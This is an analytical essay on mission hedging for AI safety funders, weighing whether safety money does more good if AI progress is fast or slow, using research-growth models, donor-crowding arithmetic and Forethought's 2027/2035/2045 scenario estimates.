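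Beyond that point, each doubling of resources adds roughly the same chance of success. If z is the total spent, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/z, so a field that has spent ten times as much gains a tenth as much from it. Slow-progress worlds give people longer to work on the problem, so an extra dollar adds less there and R is above 1.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applied this rule to AI safety, comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Five researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed how much more total work the later problem would receive. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. If diminishing returns were the only difference, R would be about 10. That number is out of date, since the earlier period ends in 2035 and most current forecasts for AI's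 arrival fall within or close to it.

The same paper has another model in which work attracts more work, so a grant that makes the field 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. Since each 1% adds the same chance of success, the grant does equal good whenever AI arrives, and R is 1. This model fits money spent early on training researchers better than money that stays invested until just before the deadline.

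The 1/z rule also fails if part of the job has a known minimum size. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task of unknown difficulty combined with a long, predictable one. A safety method might take one afternoon or twenty years to discover, but developers would still have to test it and build it into their systems. If the world ends before they can finish, even a lucky discovery is wasted. The larger the fixed part is, the stronger the case for expecting safety money to do little good when progress is fastest.

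### Ideas drawn from an urn

Dickens preferred to think of research as drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might solve the problem, and researchers try the most promising ones first. If AI arrives quickly, they will have tried only a few, so the next idea is likely to be a good one, whereas if it arrives slowly, the ideas left will be unlikely to work.

Suppose each draw has an independent 1% chance of solving the problem. If researchers will make 50 draws without the fund, there is a 61% chance that none of them succeeds, so an extra draw adds 0.61 percentage points to the chance of success. If they will make 200, the extra draw adds only 0.13 points. R is about 4.5, even though every draw is equally promising, because in a slow-progress world somebody else has probably solved the problem anyway. (The essay states this backwards, saying that the chance of somebody else drawing the same idea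 falls as timelines lengthen. Its conclusion requires the chance to rise.)

The result depends on what is in the urn. If exactly one of 1,000 equally promising ideas works, and researchers never try the same idea twice, every new draw adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is the tenth or the nine-hundredth, so R is 1. Dickens assumes a very large urn when approximating a dollar's value as proportional to the speed of AI progress, and acknowledges that a more accurate model of the urn would weaken the case for hedging.

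Newer arguments for focusing on fast progress are similar. *Timelines to what?* repeats Greenblatt's point that more people, including world leaders, will turn to the problem if there is time, so an early contributor is less replaceable in a short timeline. In the urn model, this means more people are drawing when progress is slow. Greenblatt also points out that people can aim better when they know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. In the urn model, this would mean people could choose their draws better in the fast-progress world.

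In the urn model, a field is most productive when it has barely started, because one idea can be enough even if the rest of the research is unfinished. Under a narrow threshold, however, such a field cannot finish in time.

### Money that grows until AI arrives

The compound-until-AGI model, also in Dickens's essay, accounts for investment returns. The fund grows until AI arrives, and each additional dollar adds a smaller chance of solving alignment. A dollar isn't inherently more useful in fast worlds, so R is 1 for a fund of fixed size. But the fund has less time to grow if AI arrives early.

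In a simplified example, a $100 million fund grows at 5% a year and AI arrives in either 5 or 15 years. The fund reaches about $128 million in the fast-progress world and $208 million in the slow-progress world. A dollar invested today grows by the same factor as the fund, but each dollar eventually spent does less good the larger the fund is. At γ = 2, today's dollar does 1.63 times as much good in the fast-progress world as in the slow-progress world. The ratio is 1.28 at γ = 1.5, exactly 1 at γ = 1, and 0.78 at γ = 0.5.

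Compounding therefore makes faster progress lower the value of safety money only if γ is below 1, a case Dickens did not consider, but it does weaken the case for hedging. If a dollar's value were proportional to the speed of progress, measured as one divided by the years until AI arrives, it would be three times as high in the fast-progress world. With compounding and γ = 2, it is only 1.63 times as high. Dickens found no plausible inputs under which the next dollar should go to an AI hedge instead of a better diversified portfolio with some borrowing, though the best overall portfolio still held a modest amount of the hedge.

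That result does not support mission leveraging. A hedge can be worth less than some other improvement to the portfolio even when the opposite position is worth nothing. In this model, a fund with γ above 1 would still be wrong to short AI shares for the sake of the mission.

### When money does most in the middle

The narrow threshold creates a problem that doesn't show up when only two worlds are compared. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, in which research reaches 5%, 37% and 272% of the median requirement. A dollar is worth 0.09 in the fast and slow worlds and 0.66 in the middle one. Suppose also that AI shares return 50% more than a safe asset in the fast world, the same in the middle one and 50% less in the slow one.

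The covariance between the shares' return and impact per dollar is zero. A dollar in AI shares produces 0.28 units of expected good, the same as a dollar in the safe asset or in an asset with the opposite pattern of returns. Impact per dollar varies sevenfold across the three worlds, but the fund can't take advantage of that by buying or shorting AI shares. Since either position still adds risk, the fund should hold roughly what an ordinary investor would. Donors with most of their wealth in AI companies would get no benefit for the mission from that concentration.

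A better match would be a position that pays when AI progress is close to what people expected. If its relative returns were −25%, +50% and −25%, it would do about 0.38 units of good per dollar, a third more than the safe asset. Investors can approximate this pattern by selling options, contracts that let the buyer trade a share at a set price later. The seller collects a fee and keeps most of it if the share price hardly moves, but can lose many times the fee if the price moves far. A fund that sold too many options could have nothing left in either extreme. AI share prices can also move sharply for reasons unrelated to the speed of progress, so the fund could lose money even when progress is close to expectations, which is when its money would do the most good.

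The balance is also sensitive to how much research the field does. If the field did 2.7 times as much in every world, it would reach 14%, 100% and 739% of the median requirement in the three worlds, and a dollar would be worth 0.40, 0.40 and 0.01. AI shares would do about 24% more good than the safe asset. If the field did 2.7 times less, it would reach 2%, 14% and 100%, and a position with the opposite returns to AI shares would have the same advantage over the safe asset. A covariance near zero can mean that the speed of progress hardly matters to the mission, or that it matters a great deal and the fund happens to be near the peak.

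### Evidence that would separate the models

To judge whether the value of an extra dollar is still rising, a fund could ask experts how likely alignment research is to be sufficient if the field does half as much as expected, as much as expected, or twice as much. The value is still rising if the second doubling adds more than twice as much probability as the first, because the second doubling also costs twice as much. Answers of 1%, 5% and 20% would put the expected amount of research below the point where a dollar is worth most. Answers of 24%, 50% and 76% would put it above that point, even though each doubling adds the same 26 percentage points. The experts would have to assume the same kind of AI in all three cases, or their answers would also reflect other differences between fast and slow worlds.

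Past research problems offer another check. The Global Priorities Project suggested looking at a broad class of solved problems to learn how widely difficulty varies. If solutions often came after very little work, that would support the urn or a very wide threshold. If they came only after several necessary pieces were in place, a narrow threshold would be more plausible. Such a sample is biased because it leaves out problems nobody has solved. Cases in which separate groups made the same discovery would also help. If the later group was usually only a year or two behind, researchers in a slow-progress world would make most discoveries without the fund's help.

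Alignment research should help show whether unfinished work is useful. If half-developed methods already make AI systems less dangerous, and keep doing so as systems become more capable, a dollar can do good before the whole problem is solved. If the methods work up to some level of capability and then all fail together, researchers may need a complete solution before the most advanced systems arrive. Tests on today's systems cannot settle which is true, because the methods might fail only in systems nobody has built yet.

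Experts currently disagree enormously about the difficulty of alignment, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls a major crux. A fund that gives weight to many of them will be very uncertain about the difficulty, even if each expert is confident, and that uncertainty favours assets that pay off when progress is fast. But some of it shouldn't affect the portfolio. If alignment is impossible, or so easy that developers will manage it anyway, extra research money achieves nothing at any speed of progress. The fund needs to know how uncertain the difficulty is within the range where its money could change the outcome. A range of a few times the field's likely spending would support a very different portfolio from a range of a thousand times.

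## What a safety dollar's value depends on in fast and slow worlds

The difficulty of alignment decides only part of what a safety dollar achieves. There must also be a future worth protecting, the dollar has to buy useful work before it is too late, and other donors should not have been about to pay for the same work. For money spent on preventing an AI takeover, impact per dollar is the product of four factors:

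worth of the future at stake × risk reduced per unit of useful work × useful work a dollar buys in time × share others would not have funded

Each factor has a ratio between the fast-progress and slow-progress worlds, and R is the product of the four ratios. The same formula works for money spent on improving the future if the first factor is the chance of avoiding takeover and the second is the improvement per unit of work.

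Other donors can lower the value of a fund's next dollar in two ways. They may pay for the project the fund planned to support, or they may fund the best projects and leave only weaker ones. Both effects belong in the last factor. To avoid counting them twice, the second factor has to compare the value of a unit of work in fast and slow worlds at the same total amount of work.

### Reasons on both sides

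How good the future is depends heavily on who holds power after AI has transformed the world. Fast progress has an advantage here, because the leading AI companies are now in the West, and Forethought expects authoritarian governments, above all China's, to gain influence the longer transformative AI takes. But if progress is slow, AI will probably also improve more gradually once it can do its own research, which would give institutions more time to stop a few people from using it to seize control of nearly everything.

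The same amount of safety work may remove more risk when progress is fast, because there is more risk to remove. Safety researchers also have close ties to the companies now in the lead, so those companies are more likely to adopt their methods than a government project or a Chinese one would be. But many of those methods use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and Forethought expects such methods to work less well if capabilities jump.

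How much useful work a dollar can buy in time depends largely on hiring. Forethought thinks that with only a year or two left, new organisations could not start up and train researchers quickly enough to absorb tens of billions of dollars. But its podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI able to replace human staff would remove the hiring problem. A fund that plans to spend its money within fifteen years could use such AI if progress is fast, but might still be recruiting people if progress is slow.

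The last factor pushes a safety dollar's value up in a fast-progress world because, as Forethought points out, governments and philanthropists would have had less time to notice the danger and pay for work on it. It also pushes the value down because many of the donors who already care about the danger own AI shares and would be far richer in that world. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), from Manifund, a nonprofit platform that mostly funds AI safety projects, makes this second effect central to its case.

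### How moderate differences multiply

Two funders can hold similar views on every factor and still disagree about the portfolio. The figures below are invented, and each gives the fast-progress world relative to the slow-progress world.

| Factor | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the future at stake | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Risk reduced per unit of useful work | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Useful work a dollar buys in time | 0.6 | 0.8 |
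| Share others would not have funded | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A and B agree on the direction of the first three factors and differ by a third or less on each. But A should favour assets that pay off when progress is slow, while B should buy AI shares. If B used A's figure for the last factor and changed nothing else, B's R would be 1.0 and B would have no reason to tilt.

If a fund knows only that each ratio lies between 0.67 and 1.5, R could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and a typical error of 1.5 times on each factor would produce a typical error of about 2.25 times on R. But the factors are related, because a sudden jump in capabilities would at once raise the risk, shorten the time for spending and enrich everyone who owns AI shares.

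### When other donors get rich in the same world

The last factor could easily be the largest, because the sums involved may differ so much between the worlds. Let F be the total that allied donors, meaning those with the same aims, spend on safety before it is too late. If the value of the next dollar is proportional to F^(−γ), then

R = R₀ × (F_fast / F_slow)^(−γ)

where R₀ is the product of the first three ratios. Suppose R₀ is 4, so that apart from other people's money a dollar does four times as much good in the fast-progress world. If allied funding is eight times larger there and γ is 1, R is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The 4 to 1 advantage for the fast-progress world has become a 1 to 2 disadvantage.

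| γ | R when R₀ is 4 and allied funding is 8 times larger in the fast-progress world | Funding gap at which R would be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 16 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2 times |

Here γ applies to the whole field's money, since a good grant opportunity is used up no matter who funds it. A small fund's size therefore has little effect on the value of its next dollar. If the fund supplies 1% of the field's money and γ is 1, doubling in size lowers that value by about 1%, while an eightfold increase in everyone else's money lowers it by about 87%.

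Donors could give eight times as much in a fast-progress world as in a slow-progress one just by keeping the shares they have. Alexander Berger, in Asterisk, put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion and thought a spending rate of around 10% a year was plausible, which would be $40 billion a year at those valuations. The same donors would give $120 billion a year if AI shares tripled in the fast-progress world, and $15 billion if the shares fell to three-eighths of their price in the slow-progress world.

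Most of that money will go to causes other than AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much new wealth could reach AI safety in the strict sense, after allowing for what donors can sell, how quickly they pay out and which causes they choose. If a tenth of these donors' giving went to safety, it would come to $12 billion a year in the fast-progress world and $1.5 billion in the slow-progress world, still a ratio of 8.

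Steadier sources of money would lower the ratio of fast-world to slow-world funding. If donors without AI shares gave another $2 billion a year in both worlds, the totals would be $14 billion and $3.5 billion, a ratio of 4. With R₀ at 4 and γ at 1, R would then be 1. If governments had time to add $10.5 billion a year in the slow-progress world but not in the fast one, the totals would be equal and R would return to 4. So the last factor depends on whether slow progress brings in more public money than it costs the field in private wealth.

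Other safety funding may also rise with AI spending. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by Manifund's head, put AI spending at 100 to 1,000 times safety spending and noted that even if this ratio stays constant, safety budgets will grow as AI spending does. At a constant ratio, an eightfold difference in AI spending between the two worlds would produce an eightfold difference in safety spending, even if no donor owned shares.

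Rich donors crowd out a fund only if they can spend their money in time. Suppose allied donors have eight times as much wealth in the fast-progress world as in the slow-progress world, but manage to spend only a quarter of it before the deadline, whereas in the slow-progress world they spend everything. Useful funding is then twice as large in the fast-progress world, so with R₀ at 4 and γ at 1, R is 2. The shortage of time also limits the fund's own spending, so when it weakens crowding it will usually lower the third factor too.

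A more basic objection is that returns to the field's spending might not diminish at all. In the threshold model, with a log standard deviation of 1, γ equals 1 + ln z, where z is the research done as a share of the median requirement. So γ is 1 at the median, 0 at 37% of it and about −2 at 5%. When γ is negative, other people's spending makes the next dollar more valuable. If research reached 5% of the median requirement in the slow-progress world and 40% in the fast one, the extra funding would make a dollar worth about seven times as much in the fast world, and R would be about 29. A fund that thinks the field is still this far from the goal should buy the shares that other safety funders own, because its money does more good when those funders are rich.

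Donors who hold AI shares give other donors a reason to hold something different, which is why Harris and Dickens estimated a negative mission-correlated return for a company in which other donors had much of their wealth. When a source of funding dries up, the remaining money can do more good. The effective altruism movement lost such a source in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's main donors, collapsed. *What if the third wave is a puddle?* compares the expectations of 2026 with the talk of "megaprojects" that preceded the collapse. A fund that still had money after a similar fall in AI shares could choose among good projects that had just lost their backers.

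### The 2026 dispute over waiting

In a July 2026 conversation with Tom Davidson on Forethought's podcast, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed that large donors invest now and spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Both thought that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times, which the market did not seem to have priced in. They also said that the arrival of AGI is not a deadline for spending. Donors could hire AI workers in large numbers, and those who adapted faster than big institutions would find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

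A draft of MacAskill's argument suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In its August reply, Manifund said 30 to 50% was closer. It thought that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded like letting AI take over, and it preferred to spend while people still had power. It also saw more to fund now than MacAskill did, pointing to the $20 billion it expected campaigns to spend on the 2026 American elections.

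Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, went much further in *AI #181* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible to make it go well. In this view, by the time their investments paid off, the donors would be dead, humanity would already have lost, or humanity would be winning, with plenty of funding and no good giving opportunities left.

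All three were arguing about when to give, so they compared two dates rather than the fast and slow worlds that R compares. But each position implies something about how much good a fund's remaining money would do if progress turned out to be fast, which affects R.

MacAskill's position implies a high third factor in the fast-progress world, since AI labour would let a fund turn money into work almost at once. If the other factors don't outweigh it, R is above 1 and AI shares suit the mission. The expected returns of 10 to 100 times don't affect R, but they are a separate reason to buy AI shares. If waiting multiplies a fund by 10, waiting is a mistake only if each later dollar does less than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. If it multiplies the fund by 100, the threshold is a hundredth.

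Manifund offered an example that easily passes this test. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, another $100 billion a year of AI wealth will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Waiting cuts the donor's share of the total from 50% to 1%, and in the γ = 1 case, impact falls in proportion.

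Even if no shares had risen in this example, the donor's $1 billion would have been about 1% of the $100 billion a year coming from new donors, so the rise in AI shares isn't what dilutes it. The rise does matter for a fund that holds something else. A fund with $1 billion in cash would supply about 1% of the total in a slow-progress world where AI shares stayed flat, but only 0.1% in a fast-progress world where they rose tenfold. Manifund's argument therefore implies a tenfold reduction in R. The money Manifund would hold back, at least half of the total, does more good if progress is slow, unless the first three factors together favour the fast-progress world by more than 10 to 1.

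If Mowshowitz is right, R is close to zero for money that a fund still has when the explosion comes. In the first two of his outcomes, a dollar comes too late to buy anything useful, and in the third, other people have already paid. Mowshowitz allowed donors to hedge across different futures. But if money set aside for an early explosion should be spent now, the rest is for futures in which the explosion comes late or not at all, and the fund should invest it in assets that do well in those futures. Mowshowitz did not draw this conclusion, and objected to AI investments partly because they might speed AI up. A single fund would probably have little effect on AI's speed.

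Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that people with such similar concerns disagree so much because MacAskill sees an enormous range of possible futures even if humanity survives. Steering towards the best of them could then be worth more than preventing extinction, and donors might see how to do it only once the explosion has begun. This changes the first factor and also moves the deadline. A takeover would make money for preventing it useless, but donors may still have uses for money meant to shape a surviving civilisation. In Forethought's October episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed how donors might spend money even after superintelligence.

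The claim about AI labour is harder to assess because it affects crowding in both directions. A donor who can hire any number of equally skilled AI workers will see returns diminish more slowly. If γ fell to 0.25, an eightfold gap in allied funding would cut R by a factor of only 1.7 instead of 8. But rival donors could hire the same workers, and so could spend their fortunes in time. Forethought also expects slow progress to give people a longer period in control of human-level AI labour, so slow progress may be the better setting for MacAskill's plan.

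A little evidence suggests that AI can already do some of this work. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181* that the researcher John Wentworth had found Claude finally speeding up his work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems behave. Claude was helping a human expert in that case, which is far from running a foundation on AI labour. MacAskill also worried, in the July episode, that spending well at scale may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which extra thinking cannot speed up. The same conversation covered crowding by new money, overspending that attracts grifters, and the chance that donors' values will drift while they wait. The case for waiting was described there as much weaker for small donors.

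Manifund's position has the firmest support of the three, since the rival donors exist and their shareholdings are known. MacAskill himself expects them to give. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes an interview after Anthropic's stock market listing in which he predicted "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the following year. It is still unknown whether a large fund could do much with its money during an intelligence explosion. A fund convinced that it could would have a good reason to put R above 1 despite the crowding.

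### Time to spend the gain

A slow-AI asset pays off when AI progress falls short of market expectations, which usually leaves years to spend the gain. AI shares may make their largest gains when AI is advancing faster than anyone expected and little time is left to spend them. This advantage of slow-AI assets doesn't depend on what other donors do.

Suppose a fund and the organisations it supports can use $50 million a year well. In the fast-progress world, AI shares turn the fund's $100 million into $300 million, but it has only two years to spend the money before it is too late. It spends $100 million well and has $200 million left over. In the slow-progress world, a slow-AI asset turns $100 million into $150 million, and the fund has ten years, so it can spend all of it well. The AI shares make four times as much profit but pay for only two-thirds as much useful work. If MacAskill is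 right about AI labour, the annual limit could be far higher. At $150 million a year, the fund could use the whole $300 million, and the AI shares would pay for twice as much work as the slow-AI asset.

Some projects need the extra years whatever the budget. Denkenberger, commenting on Carol N's post, gave the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories to prepare for a global catastrophe. Manifund made the same point about new organisations, which need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Money spent today also gives organisations more time. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Jeff Kaufman gave this as one reason his family greatly increased its donations, since organisations that start now can make better use of the AI donors' money when it arrives.

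This suggests that a fund's current grants are its main protection against fast progress, and its investments matter most if progress is slow. According to *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, spending more now makes it more likely that enough research is finished if AGI comes soon, while investing for longer pays for more research in total if AGI comes late. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* reviews earlier models of patient philanthropy, in which waiting is worthwhile because the discount rate is low. Some of these models include the yearly risk of extinction in the discount rate, so news that AI is further away should make a donor more patient and more willing to save the gains from a slow-AI asset.

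The opposite view is that safety money would lose much of its value if AI disappointed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers were to lose about 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was not that low and reported that Claude had put it at 10%. Chen suspected that other large safety funders were also heavily exposed to AI. A commenter wondered whether this exposure was fine, "because funding is worth much less in that world?"

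That could be true, but other donors' losses would make each remaining dollar more valuable. If allied funding fell by 80% and γ were 1, the next dollar would be worth five times as much, other things equal. The crash would then lower its value overall only if it cut the other three factors, combined, to less than a fifth of their previous size. A long delay might well reduce the value of a grant made that year, because the danger would be less urgent. It would have much less effect on the value of money that a fund could keep until the danger returned.

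The advantage in timing is weaker if share prices move early. Investors who see rapid progress coming will push prices up before it arrives, and a fund that sells then may have several good years to spend its profits. A crash also does not always mean that there is time for safety work. Chen mentioned that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of another developer. Anthropic's shares would collapse and a bet against them would pay, but AI could keep advancing as fast as before.

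## Estimates of what a safety dollar is worth in each world

Published figures for R are few and rough. Some are guesses from a forum discussion, others come from a formula chosen largely for convenience, and the most careful work covers only one of the four factors that make up R.

### The 10 to 1 guess

In July 2021 Jonas Vollmer posted a quick estimate in the comments on *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, the forum version of Hillebrandt's essay. Vollmer assumed that money would be 10 times as useful in a short-timelines world as in a long-timelines one, so R is 10. Vollmer also assumed that AI companies would return 20% a year for ten years in the short-timelines world and less than the global market in the long-timelines one. Across both worlds, their expected return would be no higher than the market's, so the estimate did not rely on AI shares being underpriced. Vollmer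 set γ at 1.

With these inputs, holding AI shares instead of the global market was worth as much as an extra 2% annual return. Vollmer guessed that an investor could gain more than that if the market was underestimating short timelines, but thought the 2% result made the case for AI shares more robust. The comment includes no reason for the factor of 10 and no dates for the two worlds. Vollmer warned that little thought had gone into the inputs and that there was no sensitivity analysis.

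Later that month Dickens pointed out that an AI portfolio would be poorly diversified, and that the estimate ignored how this lowers compound returns. If AI shares have the same average yearly return as the market but a volatility of 30% instead of 15%, then when the market compounds at 5% a year, they compound at only 5% + 15%²/2 − 30%²/2, or 1.6%. If they still return 20% in the short-timelines world, they return only 1.3% a year in the long-timelines world, compared with 4.7% in Vollmer's spreadsheet. This changes the estimated benefit of 2% a year to a loss of 1.1%.

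Neither of them discussed the probability of short timelines that these returns imply. For 20% and 4.7% to average out to the market's 5%, that probability must be only about 2%, which is the main reason such a large R produced such a small benefit. If it were 30%, with the same R and the same average return, the benefit before Dickens's correction would be roughly 10 percentage points a year. Using the 2% figure today therefore means accepting a view of timelines that few people in AI safety still hold.

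Vollmer replied that a fund could offset the extra risk by holding fewer shares overall, and that the best AI position was probably above zero but well below 100%. Dickens then wrote a solver to find the best mix, and it put 8.2% in the AI portfolio and 91.8% in the global market. Dickens called the inputs fairly arbitrary and said it was easy to get a higher or lower answer. Still, the exercise changed the mind of Dickens, who a day earlier had thought that better investments probably left no room for mission hedging. Afterwards, Dickens gave a 70% chance that the best altruistic portfolio contained some mission hedging, a 50% chance that at least 10% of the portfolio was mission hedging, and a 20% chance that all of it was.

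Dickens also said that money might plausibly be 100 times as valuable in the short-timelines world, and calculated that the AI portfolio would then be worth an extra 24% a year after correcting for volatility. That figure is too high if it means a return added in both worlds. AI shares beat the market by 15 percentage points in the short-timelines world and trail it in the other, so no weighted average of the two can exceed 15. Weighting each world by its probability times the usefulness of money gives about 8 points. Dickens had no more evidence for the 100 than for the 10, and guesses can differ this much when nobody has specified which worlds are being compared.

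### Ratios that come from a formula

A year later, Dickens replaced the guess with a rule. In most of *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, he assumes the value of the next dollar is proportional to the speed of AI progress, so R is the ratio of the speeds in the two worlds. The essay does not give a value for R, but its data imply several.

Dickens's estimates of the volatility of AI progress, based on industry revenues, scores on AI tests and changes in forecasts, range from 4% to 20% a year and average about 14%. Over ten years, volatility of 14% a year gives a standard deviation of about 0.43 in the logarithm of progress. If the fast-progress world is one standard deviation above expectations and the slow-progress world is one below, R is e^(0.87), or 2.4. With volatility of 4% or 20%, R is 1.3 or 3.5.

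Forecasts of when AI will arrive give larger values of R. If speed is one divided by the number of years until AI arrives, R is the slow world's wait divided by the fast world's wait. In April 2022, the typical forecast for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 22 years. One standard deviation below that was 8 years and one above was 59, which makes R about 7. AI researchers surveyed in 2017 disagreed even more, and Dickens's two readings of that survey would make R 11 or 14.

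These numbers are larger because the spread of forecasts reflects uncertainty about how much progress is still needed, which can be large even if progress is perfectly steady. Yearly volatility measures only how much the pace of progress has varied in the past.

When Forethought chose its dates in January 2026, the end of 2027 was about 2 years away, 2035 about 10 and 2045 about 20. Under the same rule, R would be 5 for 2027 against 2035, and 10 for 2027 against 2045.

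Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimate was also about 10. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations assume that a dollar's value falls in proportion to the time or work the field gets without it. If much safety research is useless until it is complete, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. Neither calculation accounts for money that arrives too late to spend or for other donors who grow rich when AI advances quickly.

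### Forethought's probabilities for 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed estimate is in the research note that Mia Taylor and MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026. They call the benefit of lowering the risk of AI takeover "takeover impact". They call the benefit of improving the future if people avoid a takeover, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI, "trajectory impact".

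The three scenarios differ in who builds the AI that automates AI research, and in how prepared the world is. If that AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds it. Better software then drives very rapid gains in capability, before governments have invested much in safety research or signed any binding treaty. By 2035 the United States is still the more likely leader, but today's leading companies may have fallen behind other companies or a government project, perhaps after a slump in the industry. By 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

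Taylor and MacAskill then estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if no takeover occurred. They simplified the question to the chance of a "near-best" future and assumed that such a future was very unlikely unless civilisation got past four obstacles. Each probability below assumes success in the rows above it.

| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
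|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of nearly all resources | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
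| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Multiplying the four rows gives the value of the future, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. MacAskill's estimates are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because MacAskill thinks few people's values are good enough to lead to a near-best future. This gap doesn't affect the choice between scenarios, which depends only on the ratios between each person's own estimates. By Taylor's published figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much on 2035 timelines as on 2027 timelines, and 1.93 times as much as on 2045 timelines. By MacAskill's, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58.

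Taylor's published probability for 2045 is 0.14, but the probabilities in that column multiply to 0.157. Correcting this lowers the 1.93 to 1.75. (MacAskill's probabilities multiply to 0.042, which raises the 1.58 to 1.62.) Both authors still value the 2035 future most.

The first row has the clearest reasoning. It depends on who might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Taylor put China's chance of gaining one at 10%, 30% and 50% on the three timelines, and the chance that extreme concentration of power would follow at about 50%. The American chance was 85%, 55% and 35%, with a coup risk that fell from 22% to 10% and then 7%, because slower progress gives people more time to resist a coup. Longer timelines therefore increase the risk from China but reduce the risk of an American coup, which is why 2035 does best.

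But that row accounts for little of the difference between 2027 and 2035. If only the first two rows counted, the 2035 future would be worth 1.04 times as much as the 2027 future for Taylor and 1.06 times as much for MacAskill. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, where the evidence is weakest. Taylor described those numbers as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. Open societies may be better at finding good ideas, or they may be vulnerable to persuasive AI-made ideologies that a state with tight control over information could keep out.

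Before doing the exercise, both authors had expected longer timelines to look better. They were surprised by how much China's growing influence counted against a long delay. They warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank 2027 first. They considered the calculation less important than the idea behind it, which is that any comparison of timelines should include the value of the future.

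### From the worth of the future to the worth of a dollar

These ratios compare only the prize, which does not depend on who lowers the risk. To get R for money spent on preventing takeover, a fund must also estimate D, the risk that one dollar removes in the fast-progress world divided by the risk it removes in the slow-progress world. D combines the other three factors: how much a unit of work helps, how much work a dollar buys in time to matter, and how much of that work others would have funded.

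If 2027 is the fast-progress world and 2035 the slow one, R is 0.77 × D using Taylor's probabilities and 0.64 × D using MacAskill's. For R to exceed 1, a dollar has to remove 1.3 to 1.6 times as much risk in the 2027 scenario. Vollmer's guess of 10 would be well above that range. Even if it left out only the worth of the future, R would still be about 6 or 8.

Forethought gives no number for D, but it says that researchers and policy specialists who know the field and can start at once plausibly clear the threshold, so they should concentrate on timelines nearer 2027. Funders probably do not clear it, because shortages of people would matter more than shortages of money if only a year or two were left. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on timelines nearer 2035, which amounts to judging that R is below 1 for 2027 against 2035.

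However, the note does not advise funders to prefer the slowest world. If 2035 is the fast-progress world and 2045 the slow one, the future is worth 1.6 to 1.8 times as much in the fast one, and R is below 1 only if a dollar removes less than about 60% as much risk by 2035 as by 2045. A fund that expects AI research to be automated around 2031, as Greenblatt's median suggests, might reasonably call 2027 fast and 2035 slow. A fund that expects it around 2040 would compare 2035 with 2045, and the same table would give it more reason to hold AI shares.

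Part of the case for later dates should also be excluded when estimating R. One reason in the note is that resources have longer to grow. At its suggested growth rate of 10% to 25% a year, the effective altruism community's resources would multiply by between 2 and 6 over eight extra years. R compares funds of equal size in both worlds, so a fund's own growth shouldn't lower it. If anything, growth in other people's resources is a reason for a higher R, because a larger field in 2035 will already have paid for more of the best work. Converting Forethought's advice to funders directly into a value of R would therefore probably make it too low.

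On the other hand, funders have less time to spend than when the note appeared. Under the 2027 scenario, they had nearly two years to make grants at the start of 2026, and in December they have about one. If a large fund still has most of its money when that scenario arrives, D for the unspent part will be close to zero unless AI labour can absorb it almost immediately.

For money meant to improve the future, the note favours timelines of more than ten years. It expects a takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, but leaves open whether the opportunity to improve the future would be larger or smaller. It gives no numbers. If the opportunities are equal, R is the ratio of the probabilities of avoiding takeover, which is far from 1 only if takeover is quite likely. Takeover risks of 40% and 20% gave an R of 0.75 in the earlier example, but risks of 10% and 5% would give 0.95.

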